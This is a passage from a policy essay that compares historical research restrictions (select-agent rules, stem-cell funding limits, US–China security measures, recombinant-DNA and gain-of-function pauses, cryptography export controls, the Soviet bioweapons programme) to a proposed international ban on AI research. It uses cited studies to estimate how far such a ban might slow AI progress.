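The American rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, resemble MIRI's controlled tier. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002, around the time of the anthrax letters, require laboratories that hold anything on the list to register and staff with access to pass a security check.

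Dias and colleagues measured the effects in a 2010 study by counting research papers on two listed organisms and one unlisted organism. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), a digest from an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, gives the number of papers per million dollars of American funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
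| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the listed organisms would otherwise have followed the same trend as the unlisted one, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules may not explain all of this increase. Morse (2015) points out in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that the study did not account for changes in the type of research or the rising cost of animals and high-security laboratories. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules, but the criticism is reasonable, especially because funding for anthrax research grew so suddenly.

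Scientists published more papers on both listed organisms each year after 2002, because funding had risen, and more institutions took part. But many newcomers soon left the field, and international collaboration on anthrax declined. In interviews, researchers complained about paperwork and slow exchanges of samples. About 40% of researchers in an earlier survey had spent research money on security upgrades. Even so, 93% of the investigators in a later survey thought the government should regulate these organisms.

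It is harder to tell whether the rules made anyone safer. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, but there are no comparable figures from before the rules. People with some training can also collect many of the listed organisms from nature.

The rules at first treated every listed organism alike, which made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. A 2010 executive order created a stricter tier, and officials put 13 agents in it. A controlled tier for AI could similarly make research more expensive without reducing it, particularly at well-funded companies.

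### Limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers on these cells and, for comparison, those that cited 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both subjects in 1998, but Bush's policy affected only the stem cell research.

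American follow-on research was 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower on average in 2004–07, relative to work in other countries and allowing for the trend in RNA interference. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The fall began in 2001, so uncertainty after the presidential election may have contributed.

The best-connected scientists recovered first. Stem-cell output from the top 25 American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, but output from other institutions did not fully recover. Harvard's stem-cell institute had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level only in 2001.

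*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found that federal funding restrictions had no significant effect on the total number of American papers between 2001 and 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of the world's papers on these cells, the same share as in RNA interference. American output could still have fallen sharply at first, because the field produced only 42 papers in its first five years, too few to have much effect on the decade's total. Within the United States, research moved to states that funded it, such as California and Massachusetts.

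The same paper gives some evidence about tougher restrictions. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as "constrained", most of which had made some of this research illegal. These countries took part in 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells. For Germany, where creating embryos for research is a crime, the figures were 4% and 8%. Countries with permissive rules had a larger share of the embryonic work than of other stem-cell research, so some of the embryonic work probably moved there. National attitudes may explain part of the pattern, since countries that ban such research tend to have fewer people who want to do it.

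Frontier AI companies, which pay for their own research, would not even have to look for donors as Harvard did.

### Security measures against China

Recent American measures against Chinese espionage show how a restriction can discourage lawful work. Around 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 113,000 American scientists from 2015 to 2021, comparing those who had previously worked with colleagues in China to those whose foreign colleagues were in other countries.

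The productivity of the first group declined relative to the second. The impact of its work, measured by citations, fell by 10%, according to the American television station KTVZ. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that both countries published less than the rest of the world in the most affected fields in 2019 and 2020. The pandemic makes the 2020 result hard to interpret.

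After the US Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to study in the United States, according to Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries' science, analysis finds*. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the fields that US technology restrictions targeted, compared with other fields. In an experiment by Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, American policymakers and scientists were less willing to support a research proposal with a partner in China than an otherwise identical one with a partner in Germany.

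Most of this collaboration was legal. An AI research list could also discourage permitted work, including joint safety research. Based on Gan's model, such research may help an agreement last. The list would also require American and Chinese experts to inspect each other's laboratories when many scientists have learned to avoid such contacts.

### Pauses in biology

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria that carried new toxin genes or DNA from tumour viruses. The request reduced this research, but Soviet scientists continued their experiments. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

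The pause delayed the field by a few months and gave researchers time to agree on rules. It was a fairly easy case, because only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders had proposed the pause themselves, and the genetic engineering industry did not yet exist. Genentech, its first big company, was founded in 1976.

Two later pauses concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work in January 2012. They planned to wait 60 days but waited a year. In October 2014, the US government suspended its funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The suspension halted 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten resume. In December 2017, the government replaced the suspension with case-by-case review.

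Nobody seems to have measured how much work the suspension prevented or moved abroad. It led to arguments over how to define the work it covered. In 2016, the NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, go on making hybrid bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, China, because it had decided that the suspension did not cover them. Five years later, the NIH told Congress that one hybrid had made mice sicker than the original virus did. These viruses were not close relatives of the one that causes Covid-19. Reviewers of AI research would face the same difficulty if they had to predict a "dramatic" saving from a project plan.

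An executive order of May 2025 set the present approach. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Violators can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order works mainly through federal funding, although it also called for a plan to cover privately funded work.

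### Cold War limits on cryptography

From the 1950s, the United States treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules, but this did not stop American academics from studying it. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. RSA, a practical way to do this, followed in 1977.

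British intelligence discovered an equivalent of RSA in 1973 and kept it secret until 1997, but outsiders found the method independently four years after the British discovery. Outsiders could likewise rediscover a banned AI method if it followed naturally from published work.

Export controls on encryption affected products more than research. American companies sold weaker encryption abroad, while foreign competitors could offer stronger versions. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread to other countries over the internet. The government removed most of the controls in 2000, after pressure from industry and several court cases.

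The controls may have helped American intelligence eavesdrop for many years, but outsiders can't measure that benefit. They also harmed web security much later, because web software kept supporting the weak export versions of encryption. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers and websites to use these versions.

### The Soviet weapons programme and its scientists

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development and production of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From about 1974, a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to work on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons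 in 1969, so the ban mainly restrained countries that were willing to comply.

The programme also shows how long a big project can stay hidden. Foreign governments waited some 15 years for a detailed account from inside, until Vladimir Pasechnik became the first senior Biopreparat scientist to defect in 1989. If each of 20,000 workers had had a 1% chance of reporting the programme in any given year, as in the earlier illustration, there would have been about 200 reports a year. But workers in a closed society had little opportunity to talk to foreigners, and many knew only their own part of the work. Western governments had clues, including an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

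After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid tens of thousands of scientists for civilian projects, usually at the institutes where they already worked.

The best evidence on the centre's success is a survey of about 600 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it, which suggests the money helped. But grants may have gone to people who were already less inclined to leave, and the survey recorded only what scientists said they would do. Nobody knows how many would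 have gone without the centre. The centre also couldn't get Russia to open its military biology laboratories to foreigners. Russia later withdrew, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

A similar centre for AI researchers would cost more per person but would still be affordable. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. But some could expect far more from company shares, and few would be short of money the way Russian scientists were in the 1990s.

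### How AI research compares

The table compares the restricted work in each case with research on AI methods.

| Research | Ease of recognising it | Rare materials or facilities | People able to do it | Money it promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret wartime patents | High, since inventors described their work to the government | Depended on the invention | Many firms | Often large, but the government was a major customer |
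| Listed pathogens | High | Samples and secure laboratories | About 13,000 with approved access in 2012, including technicians | Mostly grants |
| Human embryonic stem cells | High | Embryos or existing cell lines | Few at first | Possible treatments, years away |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Fairly high | Special enzymes | Few laboratories | Little at the time |
| Gain-of-function research | Disputed | Viruses and secure laboratories | Few research groups | Mostly grants |
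| Cryptography | High | None | Many mathematicians and programmers | Large by the 1990s |
| Soviet biological weapons | Low, because vaccine research looks similar | Dangerous cultures and production plants | Tens of thousands | State salaries |
| AI methods | Low, because the gain may appear only at larger scale | Many chips for large tests, few for small ones | Perhaps tens of thousands, as well as AI systems | Enormous |

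Even the pathogen list, which names particular organisms, has gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that, for viruses, the list covers genetic material only when someone has the whole genome. An AI regulator would have no equivalent of a genome to check for.

Of the earlier cases, cryptography is the most similar to AI research in the materials, people and money involved, and it is a discouraging precedent for restricting that research. The comparison is imperfect because a new encryption method works on an ordinary computer, whereas turning a new training method into a frontier model takes many chips. Controlling chips could therefore limit the harm from a leaked AI method, an option that did not exist for encryption.

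None of these cases tested a ban that the leading countries enforced together. Stem-cell scientists could find partners in Britain or Israel, but under MIRI's agreement there might be no permissive country with enough chips. Scientists' attitudes also matter. Many stem-cell researchers thought Bush's policy was wrong and looked for ways around it, while the geneticists of 1974 had called for a pause themselves. AI researchers who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone might behave more like the geneticists, but those who expected it to cure diseases or make them rich probably wouldn't. Earlier governments also didn't have to worry that machines would continue the research after people stopped.

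Most of the studies count papers or patents, so they would miss a scientist who kept working without publishing. Similar counts would miss a secret AI project, so a fall in published research could make a ban look more effective than it was.

Even so, the largest effects in these figures are well short of the 90–99% cut that Scher guesses a ban would achieve. American stem-cell research was down 59% when averaged over its worst two years, and then recovered. The ten constrained countries' share of embryonic research was 61% below their share of other stem-cell work. Suppose a ban cut AI research effort by 60%, and the efficiency of AI methods would otherwise triple each year. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would then take 10.5 years instead of 4.2 if progress is proportional to effort, or 6.6 years if it is proportional to the square root of effort.
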